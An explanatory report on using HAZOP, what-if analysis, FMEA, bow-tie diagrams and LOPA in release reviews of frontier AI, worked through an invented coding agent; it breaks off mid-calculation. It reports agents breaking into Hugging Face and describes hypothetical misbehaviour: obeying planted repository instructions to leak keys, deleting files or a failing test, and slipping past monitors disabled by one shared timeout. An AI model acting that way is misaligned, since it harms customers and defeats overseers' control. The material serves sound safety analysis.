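# Structured hazard analysis in safety reviews of frontier AI releases

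## What a release safety review decides and what a hazard analysis records

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. In a release safety review, people at the company developing such a model decide whether it is safe enough before letting staff work with it or selling access to the public. These reviews are still mostly voluntary. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated a frontier safety framework, which sets out how a company plans to manage risk as its models improve. They also note that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of these practices into law.

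Hazard analysis predates safety reviews of AI releases. Engineers in chemical plants and aviation, and safety staff in hospitals, work through a design or procedure piece by piece, looking for ways it could lead to harm, and record what they find.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Identification finds the sources of risk, the events that might follow, the controls already in place and the consequences. Evaluation compares the risk with criteria fixed beforehand to decide whether to accept it. Hazard analysis is mainly part of identification, and the release decision, which should draw on it, is part of evaluation. If a company is strict about the decision but careless in identifying hazards, the decision rests on whichever dangers somebody happened to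 think of. The paper describes the application of established hazard-analysis techniques to frontier AI as "comparatively limited".

### From training to public release

OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes how the company reviews models across three stages. In research, OpenAI trains and tests models inside sandboxes, closed computing environments that limit what a model can reach. In internal deployment, its employees use the model for practical work. In external deployment, people and organisations outside the company get access. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next, and each review covers both the model and its safeguards.

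Reviewers need different assurances as a model moves from research to internal deployment. During research, OpenAI does not yet trust a model's alignment, the degree to which it behaves as its developer intends, so it relies on containment and monitoring. Since its agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, it has trained frontier models with no live internet access, behind virtual machines and network barriers that cut off the whole computing cluster. The restrictions are much looser during internal deployment. Employees can give a model access to the wider internet, the workplace chat service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to a Chinese news summary of the post, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. At this stage, OpenAI relies more on alignment, system-level protection and real-time monitoring, and watches particularly for agents that bypass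 security restrictions or send sensitive data to unauthorised destinations.

A model with access to its developer's own code and infrastructure can do serious damage during the internal stage, which is easy to underrate because no customer is involved. A company that reviewed only the public launch would be reviewing the model after it had already had the chance to do that damage.

The evidence for these reviews comes mainly from tests. A capability test measures what a model can do in a dangerous field such as cyberattack or biology, ideally when it is pushed to the limit of its ability. A safeguard test checks whether a protection holds. Red-teaming, in which people or models play the attacker, can serve either purpose. For example, OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet from inside the research sandboxes or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from.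 OpenAI also tests alignment directly, and its *How we measure alignment* describes fixed sets of tasks, observation of models in real use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. Some of the fixed tasks check whether an agent exceeds its permissions or attacks infrastructure outside its authorised task.

It is uncertain how well such tests predict behaviour after release. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before deployment. But OpenAI found, to its surprise, that models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about what a test is meant to measure) respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in production. The tests therefore provide some information, but a pass does not establish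 how the model will act in situations they don't cover.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the company's rulebook for the most severe risks, gives the fullest description of who decides. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version. Under the 2025 text, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across OpenAI recommends what safeguards a model needs. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), also from OpenAI, explains that the group reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then judges the risk that remains. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision and, according to a Dutch report, Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases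 kan blokkeren*, can delay a release until the model meets safety criteria.

The November 2026 wording is looser. OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee, which now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The wording does not specify which determinations go to either body. Outside experts can inform the process, but everyone who recommends, decides or oversees belongs to OpenAI or its board.

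### An invented release, and the terms it needs

In a hypothetical case, a company has finished its capability tests and wants to release a coding agent, a model that carries out programming tasks with little supervision. A customer might ask the agent to repair a failing test. The agent can edit the customer's repository (the store of a project's code), run commands, and reach a few approved network addresses.

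In this report, a hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions. The hazard here is that the agent acts outside the task the customer gave it. This may do no damage, for example if the agent only reformats a file nobody asked it to touch. Any harm that follows is the consequence. A cause is whatever brings the hazard about, and a safeguard is anything that stops a cause from producing the hazard or limits the harm afterwards.

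This sense is somewhat narrower than the usual one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety arguments for frontier AI, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, so a model's skill at hacking could itself count as a hazard. Reserving the word for a state of the whole system, including its permissions, network and users, gives a team more to analyze than a skill alone would, because they can ask what would put the system into that state and what would keep it out.

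A hazard log is the running list of the hazards a team has identified, with the safeguards, the people responsible for them and the work still to do. For the invented agent, two lines under the hazard "acts outside the task" might read:

| Cause | Consequence | Safeguard | Owner | Open action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent follows an instruction that an outsider planted in a file of the repository | The customer's access keys end up with the outsider | List of approved network addresses | Network team | Check whether any approved address accepts uploads |
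| The agent deletes files outside the repository to free disk space | The customer loses data | Limit on the folders the agent can change | Sandbox team | Test the limit with commands that follow links out of the folder |

In October 2026, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA gave an official definition of something close to this hazard. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set on the task, or the operator's means of human oversight. "Uninstructed" excludes anything that an operator or an adversary directed the agent to do. The deletion in the second line of the log could therefore count as a control incident, if it were significant, but the theft in the first could not, because an adversary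 ordered it. The distinction is sensible for an agency that wants to know when AI agents misbehave without being told to. But a hazard analysis of the product has to cover both events, because the customer loses the keys either way.

The log is easy to confuse with two other documents, the safety case and the risk report. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI has begun to introduce safety cases, though in September it still called them an "aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A risk report is a developer's published assessment of its models' risks and the safeguards against them. The log is a working document that provides material for the safety case, and the risk report makes some of the results public.

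Both depend on which hazards the team found and logged. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) points out that the writers of a safety case have to break the overall risk into individual risks before they can make claims about them and gather evidence. If nobody on the team thought of uploads through an approved address, the safety case will contain no claim about them, yet a reader may still find every claim in it well supported.

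### Why a capability threshold is not a hazard analysis

Frontier safety frameworks rely heavily on what Bengio and colleagues call if-then commitments, in which a company commits to adding safeguard Y if a model can do X. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, tracks three areas of capability and sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold in each: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI then requires a set standard of security, and it requires safeguards against misuse before any external release. If a model reaches Critical in any area, OpenAI will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

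Such rules commit the company before it knows the test results, which makes it harder to rationalize a launch, and they let the company repeat the same tests on every new model. OpenAI says it wants methods that scale partly because it is releasing models faster. A team that examines a whole design part by part cannot easily keep up with that pace.

Someone has to choose which capabilities a release review covers. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with the tools of about 2021) and either immediate or irremediable. Harm counts as severe if thousands of people would die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage would reach hundreds of billions of dollars. These criteria are reasonable for deciding where to concentrate effort, but they would be an odd way to find dangers, because they keep a danger off the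 tracked list if nobody can measure it yet. OpenAI does keep a second list, for research, of capabilities that don't meet the criteria.

The choice also depends on a document's purpose. In April 2025 OpenAI said it would handle persuasion outside the Preparedness Framework. Thirteen months later OpenAI (2026) announced a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. It covers harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as cyber offence and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In it, OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI therefore works from two lists of risks for the same models, and neither list came from examining a particular product.

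If the invented agent scores below the High threshold for cybersecurity, the threshold requires no extra safeguard, yet the agent can still delete a customer's files, which takes no special hacking skill. If it scores above High, rules like OpenAI's require the company to add safeguards against malicious users before release. These may well be worth having, but adding them doesn't establish whether an approved network address accepts uploads. To learn that, somebody has to go through the addresses one at a time and consider what the agent could do with each.

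OpenAI does give the hazard some attention. At High capability in cybersecurity, its framework also requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use. Its research list includes long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction. The company adds in a footnote that its wider safety work deals with harms below the severe level, and its alignment tests cover agents that exceed their permissions. However, those tests often start from a failure already identified in a model, and such a test shows whether that failure has come back. Finding new problems is a separate task, for which developers' published frameworks mention workshops and expert discussion but no systematic method.

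*Clear, Compelling Arguments* makes a related complaint, that current approaches focus on capabilities and leave it unclear which hazardous events a frontier developer should identify. Its example is a goal that does not match what the designer wanted, which engineers have long counted as a hazard. The question is whether this becomes a hazard in frontier AI only when the system is superintelligent and scheming, and if so, who decides that. The invented agent suggests that the answer to the first part is no, because when told to make a failing test pass, it could delete the test without any scheming.

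A hazard log does not settle how much risk is acceptable, and capability thresholds do so only loosely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside grading, gives OpenAI's framework 20% for how it defines tolerable risk. It grants some credit for the definition of severe harm but finds no explicit link between that definition and the capability thresholds. A release review needs both a search for hazards and a separate standard for accepting what the search finds.

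### Finding, checking and reviewing

Three questions about these records tend to run together, and an answer to one says little about the others.

If the invented company's team never considers uploads through an approved address, the log will omit that hazard, however carefully the team fills in the rest. A different procedure, different people, or more time might have led them to it. Researchers could test how well a method finds hazards by having several teams analyze the same system, or by applying several methods to it, and counting the hazards each one misses.

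Auditability is the degree to which someone outside the team can test a record's claims against evidence. Suppose the log does contain the line about uploads, marked "blocked by the list of approved addresses". An auditor with the test results, the version of the list and the date can check whether that was true of the agent the company shipped. An auditor with only the published summary can see only that the company believes it. A fully auditable record can still omit the worst hazard, because evidence attached to its entries cannot reveal a missing entry.

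Reviewer independence means that the reviewed party does not control the reviewer's staffing, funding, access or publication. It can affect how a reviewer responds to a gap in testing. Suppose a reviewer notices that nobody ran the upload test. If she works for the team that is launching in a week, she may accept a promise to run it afterwards. An outside reviewer has less reason to accept that promise, unless the company chose her, pays her and can stop her from publishing. However, an outside reviewer may never see the file that shows the test is missing.

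## Worksheets of causes and consequences: HAZOP, what-if analysis and FMEA

The fictional company's hazard log includes uploads through an approved address because somebody happened to think of them. A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, relies less on luck. A team goes through a design part by part, using a fixed list of prompts to imagine how each part could deviate from the designer's intent. According to the IChemE Safety Centre's *Effective revalidation of risk assessments* (2024), a guide for process engineers, the chemical company ICI developed the method in the 1960s, and it has since become standard practice worldwide.

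Two related methods produce tables similar to HAZOP's. In the structured what-if technique (SWIFT), the team asks broader questions than in HAZOP and finishes sooner. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team starts from the components and lists the ways each one can fail.

### How a HAZOP works

The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016) is the international standard for the method. A trained leader guides the sessions and a recorder takes the minutes. The rest of the team are people who design, use or maintain the system, plus any specialists they need.

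Before the first session, the team needs an accurate description of the system, including the ways people could foreseeably misuse it. The study's value depends on that description. If an engineer added a network address last week and nobody updated the diagram, the team will examine an outdated version of the system.

The team then divides the system into parts. A part can be a piece of equipment, but IEC also allows a step in a procedure, a signal in a control system or a clause in a contract. For each part, the team writes down the design intent, the range of behaviour the designer wants from it. It often helps to name the input and its source, the activity, and the output and its destination, which the team can then examine separately. For the coding agent's network access, the intent could be that the agent downloads published software packages from approved addresses into the sandbox.

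A guide word is a prompt for one kind of deviation from the intent. IEC gives seven basic guide words and four more for timing. The table below applies them to a different part of the agent's work, editing the customer's code so that a failing test passes.

| Guide word | Kind of deviation | What it could mean for the edit |
|---|---|---|
| No | The intended thing does not happen | The agent changes nothing and reports that the test passes |
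| More | Too much of it | The agent rewrites forty files when the repair needs one |
| Less | Too little of it | The agent corrects the fault in one of the three places where it occurs |
| As well as | Something extra happens | The agent repairs the fault and also replaces an unrelated package |
| Part of | Something is missing | The agent repairs a function but drops the security check inside it |
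| Reverse | The opposite happens | The agent brings back a fault that an earlier change had removed |
| Other than | Something else happens instead | The agent deletes the test |
| Early, late | Wrong time by the clock | The edit arrives in the middle of the customer's own product launch |
| Before, after | Wrong order | The agent goes on editing after the customer has cancelled the task |

Combining every guide word with every property of a part gives a grid. Some combinations make no sense, so the leader usually picks out the useful ones beforehand to save the team's time. This is sensible, but it lets one person remove a combination that matters. For example, the leader might drop "reverse" for a connection meant only for downloads, and the team might then not consider whether data could be sent out through it.

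For each credible deviation, the team discusses causes, consequences and existing safeguards, and records any action and who must carry it out. The session is not meant for working out remedies in detail. Below are two complete worksheet rows for the agent, set out as columns to fit the page. The second assumes that customers must approve the agent's changes.

| | Network access | Approval of changes |
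|---|---|---|
| Design intent | The agent downloads published packages from approved addresses into the sandbox | A change takes effect only after the customer has approved it |
| Guide word | Reverse | Before |
| Deviation | Data flows out of the sandbox to an approved address | The agent's new code runs before the customer has approved it |
| Causes | An approved address accepts uploads, and the agent either follows a planted instruction or posts an error log in search of help | The repository automatically tests every proposed change, and the test run executes the new code |
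| Consequences | An outsider obtains the customer's access keys | Code that nobody has read runs with the access keys of the test system |
| Safeguards | List of approved addresses, which limits where the agent connects but not what it sends | Approval step, which controls what enters the main version but not what the test system runs |
| Action | Block uploads at the network boundary, then try to send a dummy key to every address on the list | Withhold the keys from test runs of unapproved changes, then confirm this with a harmless change |
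| Owner | Network team | Integrations team |

In both rows, a safeguard works as designed but does not cover the deviation. The team could find this gap without a theory of why the agent would misbehave. In the second row, the agent may do nothing unusual, because the change it proposes could be an honest one with a serious bug.

HAZOP takes a lot of time. If the company divides its product into eight parts with four properties each, applying eleven guide words to every property gives 352 combinations. At five minutes per combination, the team would need about 29 hours.

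### What-if questions instead of guide words

SWIFT shortens the work by dropping the grid. ASEMS's *SWIFT*, part of the UK Ministry of Defence's safety guidance, describes the technique as a mixture of checklists and "what if?" brainstorming, which engineers developed as an efficient alternative where HAZOP is not appropriate. A SWIFT team considers the system as a whole rather than item by item, as a HAZOP team does. According to the same guidance, its questions come from checklists, standards and past incidents.

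For the coding agent, the leader might ask what happens if an outsider plants an instruction in the repository, if the agent loses its connection halfway through an edit, or if it breaks into an outside system, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The team still records causes, consequences, safeguards and actions, but it starts from a few dozen questions instead of several hundred combinations.

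A SWIFT team would probably find the upload problem by considering the planted instruction. It would find the problem with the automatic test run only if somebody present had seen it elsewhere or a checklist mentioned it, whereas the HAZOP guide word "Before" requires a team to consider the order of events at the approval step.

IEC places what-if analysis early in a system's life, when little information is available, or later if a less detailed analysis will do. HAZOP needs more detail and is more thorough. A developer that releases models every few weeks could reasonably use SWIFT while it is still deciding what an agent may access, and reserve HAZOP for the few parts where a mistake would be serious, such as network access and approvals.

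### FMEA and the risk priority number

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, describe the usual steps of an FMEA in hospitals, which began using the method in the early 1990s after its wide use in aerospace and car making. A team chooses a high-risk process and draws it as a flowchart. It then lists how each step can fail, with the causes and effects, scores every failure and recommends actions. The scores usually run from 1 to 10, and the team multiplies them into a risk priority number, or RPN:

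RPN = severity × probability × detectability

A high detectability score means, somewhat confusingly, that the failure is hard to detect. Failures with a higher RPN get attention first.

Two rows for the coding agent might look like this:

| Component | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Severity | Probability | Detectability | RPN | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of changed files shown to the customer | Omits renamed files | It compares files by name only | The customer spends an hour looking for a file | 3 | 8 | 8 | 192 | Compare files by content |
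| Network filter | Passes an upload to an approved address | It checks the address only | An outsider obtains the customer's access keys | 8 | 3 | 8 | 192 | Block uploads |

The missing file and the stolen keys rank as equally urgent. If the team increases both severity scores by one point, the first row rises to 4 × 8 × 8 = 256 and the second only to 9 × 3 × 8 = 216, so the missing file, a nuisance, now ranks above the theft. An extra point of severity adds the product of the other two scores, which is 64 in the first row and 24 in the second. Shebl and colleagues use these numbers to illustrate an earlier criticism by Bowles.

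The underlying mistake is to treat ranks as quantities. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. The team could label the ten severity levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, doubling each time, without changing the order of the effects. The missing file would then score 4 × 8 × 8 = 256 and the stolen keys 128 × 3 × 8 = 3,072, so their tie at 192 came from the choice of labels.

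The scale of the product also has large gaps. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur, because three factors of 10 or less can never produce a multiple of 11, 13 or any larger prime. The highest value is 1,000 and the next is 900. In addition, 24 different combinations of scores give 60, some for mild and frequent failures and others for grave and rare ones. A drop of 100 points therefore has no fixed meaning.

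A worked example from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), shows this distortion. *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025), a conference presentation that gives the author's views and not HSE policy, scores four failures of a self-driving factory vehicle. An attack on its sensors, which could hide a real obstacle, has the maximum severity of 10 but the lowest RPN, 160. Trouble choosing a route has a severity of 7 and an RPN of 168. The attack may deserve less attention, since Chambers gives it a probability of only 2, but multiplying the scores cannot establish that. A team loses little by keeping the list of failures and leaving out the RPNs.

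### Worksheets adapted to AI

OpenAI staff published a hazard worksheet for Codex, an early code-writing model that customers used through an API, in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022). The worksheet covers the source of each hazard, the events that trigger it, its effects, a risk index, the controls, their effect on the index, and the means of verifying the controls, which would be particularly useful to an auditor.

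They rated severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable), then used a lookup table instead of the RPN to turn each pair into a decision. If a hazard is rated 2B, the company must stop and fix it at once. At 2C, upper management decides whether to accept the risk. Managers must review every catastrophic hazard, however improbable. Unlike the RPN, the table connects the worksheet to the release decision.

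Khlaaf and colleagues printed three sample rows and left out the full list for lack of space. One row covers the risk that Codex, given code with bugs, may add more. They rated this 2B and expected tools that scan for security flaws, targeted training and better documentation to lower it to 2C, which would still have required a decision from upper management.

Another row concerns people who use Codex to help build weapons or aerospace systems. Its initial rating is 1E, catastrophic but improbable, because Codex could handle only narrow and tightly specified problems. Later models can handle much broader problems, so the E would not hold for a new release. Limits on the rate of requests and on generating helper functions supposedly lower the hazard to 3E. That is a change in severity, and it is hard to see how a rate limit would make a weapon less deadly. The lookup table prescribes management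 review for both 1E and 3E, so the reduction would not have changed the decision.

Khlaaf and colleagues also tested the model's capabilities before analysing its hazards, an order they admit may seem backwards. Engineers normally know roughly how a system can fail before they assess it, but they did not know this about language models, so the tests had to provide some of that knowledge.

Researchers have adapted HAZOP mainly by adding guide words. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) studies an underwater vehicle that uses machine learning to find its dock. The analysis covers three levels: the whole vehicle, the process of building the model, and the inside of the model. It adds the guide words "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "incapable" and "perturbed", the last for data that an attacker has altered. At the vehicle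 level, a camera that sends no data causes "no action", which leads to an erratic path. In the building process, a person who mislabels an image causes a "wrong label", which leads to poor accuracy.

Chambers proposes terms such as "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". Under "misinterpretation", a factory vehicle mistakes a reflective floor for open space and hits someone. The existing safeguards include emergency stop buttons, and the recommended action is to check sensor data as it arrives.

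IEC allows extra guide words if the team agrees on them before it starts. Words such as "drift" and "overconfidence" should help engineers who know factories but not machine learning, but they name faults that specialists already know. The standard words "reverse" and "other than" can lead a team to faults nobody has seen before. An experienced team might have thought of the reflective floor by using "other than". The more known faults a list contains, the closer it comes to a checklist, and IEC specifically objects to calling checklist methods HAZOP.

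Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of guide words is subjective. Their method links the levels by matching words, so it fails if different experts describe the same cause in different words. Their analysis of the model's internals treats groups of layers in the vision network as parts, each with a function such as extracting features or detecting objects. This limits the analysis, because a large language model has no comparable list of parts with agreed functions.

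Adapting FMEA to AI requires deciding what counts as a component. In one entry, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) treats the model's "alignment mechanism", such as training on human ratings, as the component. The failure mode is that "deceptive alignment occurs", the cause is that training rewards outputs that trick the reviewers, and the effect is harmful action that nobody asked for. The entry records a real concern, but its component is a whole training method and its failure mode nearly restates the danger. The paper rates the severity catastrophic and the occurrence "low but non-zero", and concludes that criticality is extreme. Under the RPN formula, a severity of 10, a probability of 1 and the worst detectability score, 10, give 100, well below the score for the list that omits renamed files.

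*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) applies FMEA to components that an engineer can inspect more easily, including retrieval, memory, tools and permissions as well as the model. Its worksheet has no numerical scores. Instead of a detectability score, it lists the signals that would reveal each failure, which are more useful to the people building the monitoring. For unsafe actions, the causes include excess permissions and a mistaken target, and the signals include an attempt to use credentials or run a destructive command. The controls are narrow permissions, an independent gate before every action, human confirmation and a way to undo the damage.

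A second group has moved FMEA from the design stage to monitoring. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), most of them at the company Reins AI, used it to sort the warnings from an auditing agent in a synthetic test of 220 runs. They replaced detectability with the breadth of a failure's impact and assigned each warning one of four severity levels from an American military standard. The rules sent 10,210 warnings to automatic tracking and only 243 to people, which would save a lot of reading. But the monitors could not tell documents with deliberately planted errors from clean ones, so the warnings being sorted did not reveal those errors.

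### What if the model has no design intent?

A HAZOP team can recognise a deviation only if it knows what the part should do. A general-purpose model may write a poem, repair a test or draft a contract, and its developer did not specify the right behaviour for each task. If the intent is "respond helpfully to any request", it is unclear what the guide words "more" or "other than" would mean. *ARGOS* (2026) makes this objection about robots that obey open-ended instructions. Hazard analyses usually begin from a fixed list of functions, such as "navigate" and "lift", but the user's instructions to these robots create both the behaviour and the risk.

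FMEA has a similar problem, because it works best when parts fail one at a time. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, a technician accepts it, and the repair is wrong even though no single component seems to have failed. They also cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. Carlucci and colleagues went further in 2026 and set both HAZOP and FMEA aside.

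This criticism seems largely right about applying the worksheets to the model itself. A developer could take the model's written rules of behaviour as the design intent and use the guide words to generate deviations from each rule. The column for causes would stay almost empty, though. An engineer can trace low pressure to a stuck valve, but a team analysing a model would often have to write "something in training".

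But the product being released has other parts, such as the permissions, the network filter and the approval step, which engineers designed for purposes they can state. HAZOP suits these parts, since IEC lists software, procedures and flows of information among the things it can be applied to. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) contains a similar hazard table. It lists access control, approvals and least privilege (giving a program only the access its task requires) as safeguards against the misuse of tools. Another entry covers an agent that chains together tools with different permission checks and so gets around all of them.

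Pan and colleagues suggest specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's and restricting its authority like that of an untrusted account. A HAZOP team would therefore assume that the model may issue any command and ask how each surrounding component would handle it. Both worksheet rows above came from this kind of question. This also makes the task finite, because the team examines the limited number of ways out of a well-built sandbox instead of the endless commands a model can produce.

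This reply works best for harm that has to cross a boundary and does much less for harm that passes through a permitted channel. If the agent delivers code with a subtle security flaw, and the customer reads it, misses the flaw and approves it, the customer is exposed even though every part worked as intended. If a chatbot explains how to culture a pathogen, the harm lies in the text, which is what the product exists to deliver. The company can add a filter and write "blocks dangerous answers" as its design intent, but somebody then has to say which answers are dangerous, which is a smaller version of the original difficulty.

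The reply is also weaker when the developer uses the model internally. A customer's agent runs in a sandbox that it should be unable to alter, but a model with access to its developer's code and infrastructure may be able to change the filters and permissions, in which case the team cannot analyse them separately from the model. Pan and colleagues would require a gate that the agent can neither disable nor alter, and the worksheet should have a row on whether the gate meets that requirement.

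A finished worksheet also doesn't stay valid for the next model. The company might put a new model into the same sandbox and copy the old rows across because no permission has changed. The IChemE Safety Centre rejects a similar shortcut in chemical plants, copying a study from one unit to an "identical" one, because two units stop being identical once people start running them. A new coding agent, for example, could discover a link out of its folder that the old one never tried. Pan and colleagues want developers to retest the affected parts after any change of model, prompt, tool or policy.

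Repeat HAZOPs of a plant find fewer significant problems after two or three rounds, so another full study is not necessarily the best response. The IChemE Safety Centre describes a "Delta HAZOP", in which an experienced team drops the guide words and looks at what has changed since the last full study. The team reviews near misses and checks whether the safety systems have acted more often than the designers assumed. An AI developer has similar data in its logs. If the network filter blocked three uploads a month under the old model and blocks three hundred under the new one, the team should reopen the row on network access, even though every upload failed.

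## Tracing safeguards: bow-tie diagrams and layers of protection

A HAZOP worksheet lists the safeguards against each deviation, but it does not record the order in which they act, and the same safeguard may appear in a dozen rows. If the network filter breaks, somebody has to search the whole worksheet to find which hazards it guarded against. A bow-tie diagram arranges the information around one event, with every safeguard on the path it should block. Layers of protection analysis (LOPA) then estimates how often something gets past every safeguard on a path.

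### Drawing the diagram

The team starts the bow-tie diagram in the middle, with the event it wants to avoid. In a chemical plant this is often a leak. For the coding agent, it is running a command outside its task. The team writes the causes on the left and the consequences on the right, and draws a line from each to the event. Preventive safeguards go on the left-hand lines, and safeguards that limit the damage go on the right-hand lines.

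*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* describes a bow-tie diagram as two older diagrams joined together. The left half is a fault tree, which works backwards from an event to the combinations of failures that could produce it. The right half is an event tree, which works forwards from the event and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether the safeguard works.

For the invented company's diagram, the team takes two causes from the hazard log, a planted instruction and a shortcut by the agent, such as deleting files to free disk space. The line from the planted instruction runs through a screen that removes suspicious text from files before the agent reads them. Both lines then run through two monitors, AI models that check the agent's work and can stop a command before it runs. The command monitor reads each command in isolation, while the session monitor reads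 it together with everything the agent has done so far.

On the right, one line leads to stolen access keys, passing a block on uploads and then a rule that keys expire after an hour. The other leads to lost files, passing a limit on the folders the agent can change and a backup of the customer's files.

Whether a safeguard counts as preventive depends on the event at the center of the diagram. If the team had chosen "access keys leave the sandbox", the upload block would move to the left side, with the preventive safeguards. Two teams can therefore draw quite different diagrams of the same product even if they agree on the facts.

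### What each safeguard depends on

A box on a line records only that somebody believes in a safeguard. To trace the safeguard, the team adds the evidence that it works, the person or group responsible for it, and whatever would disable it. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers, AIChE, includes the last of these in the bow-tie itself, as a "barrier decay mechanism" with controls of its own. For the coding agent, the trace might look like this:

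| Safeguard | Evidence that it works | Owner | What would disable it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen for planted instructions | Share of 500 planted instructions that the release version removed | Input team | An instruction in a form the test lacked, such as text inside an image |
| Command monitor | Share of out-of-scope commands that it missed in a test | Monitoring team | The model service times out and commands run unchecked |
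| Session monitor | The same test, with a separate score | Monitoring team | The model service times out and commands run unchecked |
| Upload block | Attempts to send a dummy key to every approved address | Network team | Somebody adds an address without the block |
| Expiry of keys | Attempt to use a key after an hour | Integrations team | The customer supplies a permanent key |
| Limit on folders | Commands that follow links out of the folder | Sandbox team | A software update resets the permissions |
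| Backup copy of files | None yet | None yet | The agent can delete the copy |

The last row is a safeguard in name only, because nobody has tried to recover a file from the copy and nobody is responsible for noticing if the nightly copying stops. Without the extra columns, it would look as reliable on the diagram as the upload block.

The entries for the two monitors are more worrying, because the same fault disables both. The diagram shows them as separate boxes, which suggests that a bad command has to get past each one. In a fault tree, engineers look for the minimal cut set, the smallest combination of failures that is enough to cause the event. For the agent's own shortcuts, that set has two members as long as the monitors fail separately, because both must miss the command. But a timeout in the model service disables both monitors, so the set then contains only the timeout.

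Teams can easily overlook failures with a shared cause, since hazard analysts often refuse to consider two failures at once and call it "double jeopardy". AIChE accepts that it is sometimes valid, and even necessary, to consider simultaneous failures. Failures with a shared cause clearly qualify, because only one thing has to go wrong.

### How LOPA works

*Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), a handbook from AIChE's Center for Chemical Process Safety, explains that companies developed the method (LOPA) to settle arguments about how many safeguards a plant needed. Before that, the loudest or most persistent person sometimes won. The handbook calls LOPA "semiquantitative", meaning that it uses rough numbers. LOPA was partly meant to reduce the number of cases that needed a full quantitative study.

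A LOPA team takes one cause and one consequence at a time, usually a pair that an earlier hazard analysis picked out for closer study. It estimates how many times a year the cause occurs and how often each safeguard fails when needed, then multiplies:

frequency of harm = frequency of the cause × probability that safeguard 1 fails × probability that safeguard 2 fails × …

The team compares the result with a limit the company set beforehand. If the result exceeds that limit, the company needs another safeguard or a better one.

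According to AIChE's *LOPA — A Valuable Risk-Reduction Tool*, a safeguard can be included in the formula only if it is effective, independent and auditable.

An effective safeguard prevents the consequence when it works as designed. The upload block is effective against the theft of keys, but the coding agent's list of approved addresses is not, because it does not stop uploads to those addresses.

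A safeguard is independent if it shares nothing with the cause or with any other safeguard. Suppose the company trained the model to ignore planted instructions and wants to count that training as a layer. If the cause is "the agent follows a planted instruction", the training has already failed when the cause occurs, so counting it as a layer would count the same protection twice.

A safeguard is auditable if somebody can use tests and records to check the failure rate the team claims for it. The backup copy would not count as auditable until somebody had tried to recover files from it.

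The consultancy Primatech warns that mistakes in qualifying safeguards are common, and that a safeguard may count in one scenario but not in another. The command monitor could count as a safeguard against the agent's own shortcuts. It might not count as one against a planted instruction if the command it reads contains the outsider's text, because the outsider can then address the monitor as well as the agent.

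LOPA also allows factors for circumstances that are not safeguards, such as AIChE's example of the chance that anyone is standing near a leak. For the stolen keys, a team might add the chance that a key still works when the outsider tries it. This factor would be legitimate by itself, but the team has already listed key expiry as a safeguard, so it would be counting expiry twice.

Working on one pair at a time can also hide the total risk. If the company tolerates 0.05 harmful events a year for each pair and ten pairs just meet the limit, the product as a whole could cause one harmful event every two years. Someone has to add up the frequencies for all the pairs and compare the total with a limit for the whole product.

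### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose the agent attempts 100 commands a year outside its task, and each monitor misses 1% of them. To keep the calculation short, count every command that gets past both monitors as a harmful event and ignore the safeguards on the right of the diagram. If the monitors fail independently, the frequency of harm is

100 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01 events a year,

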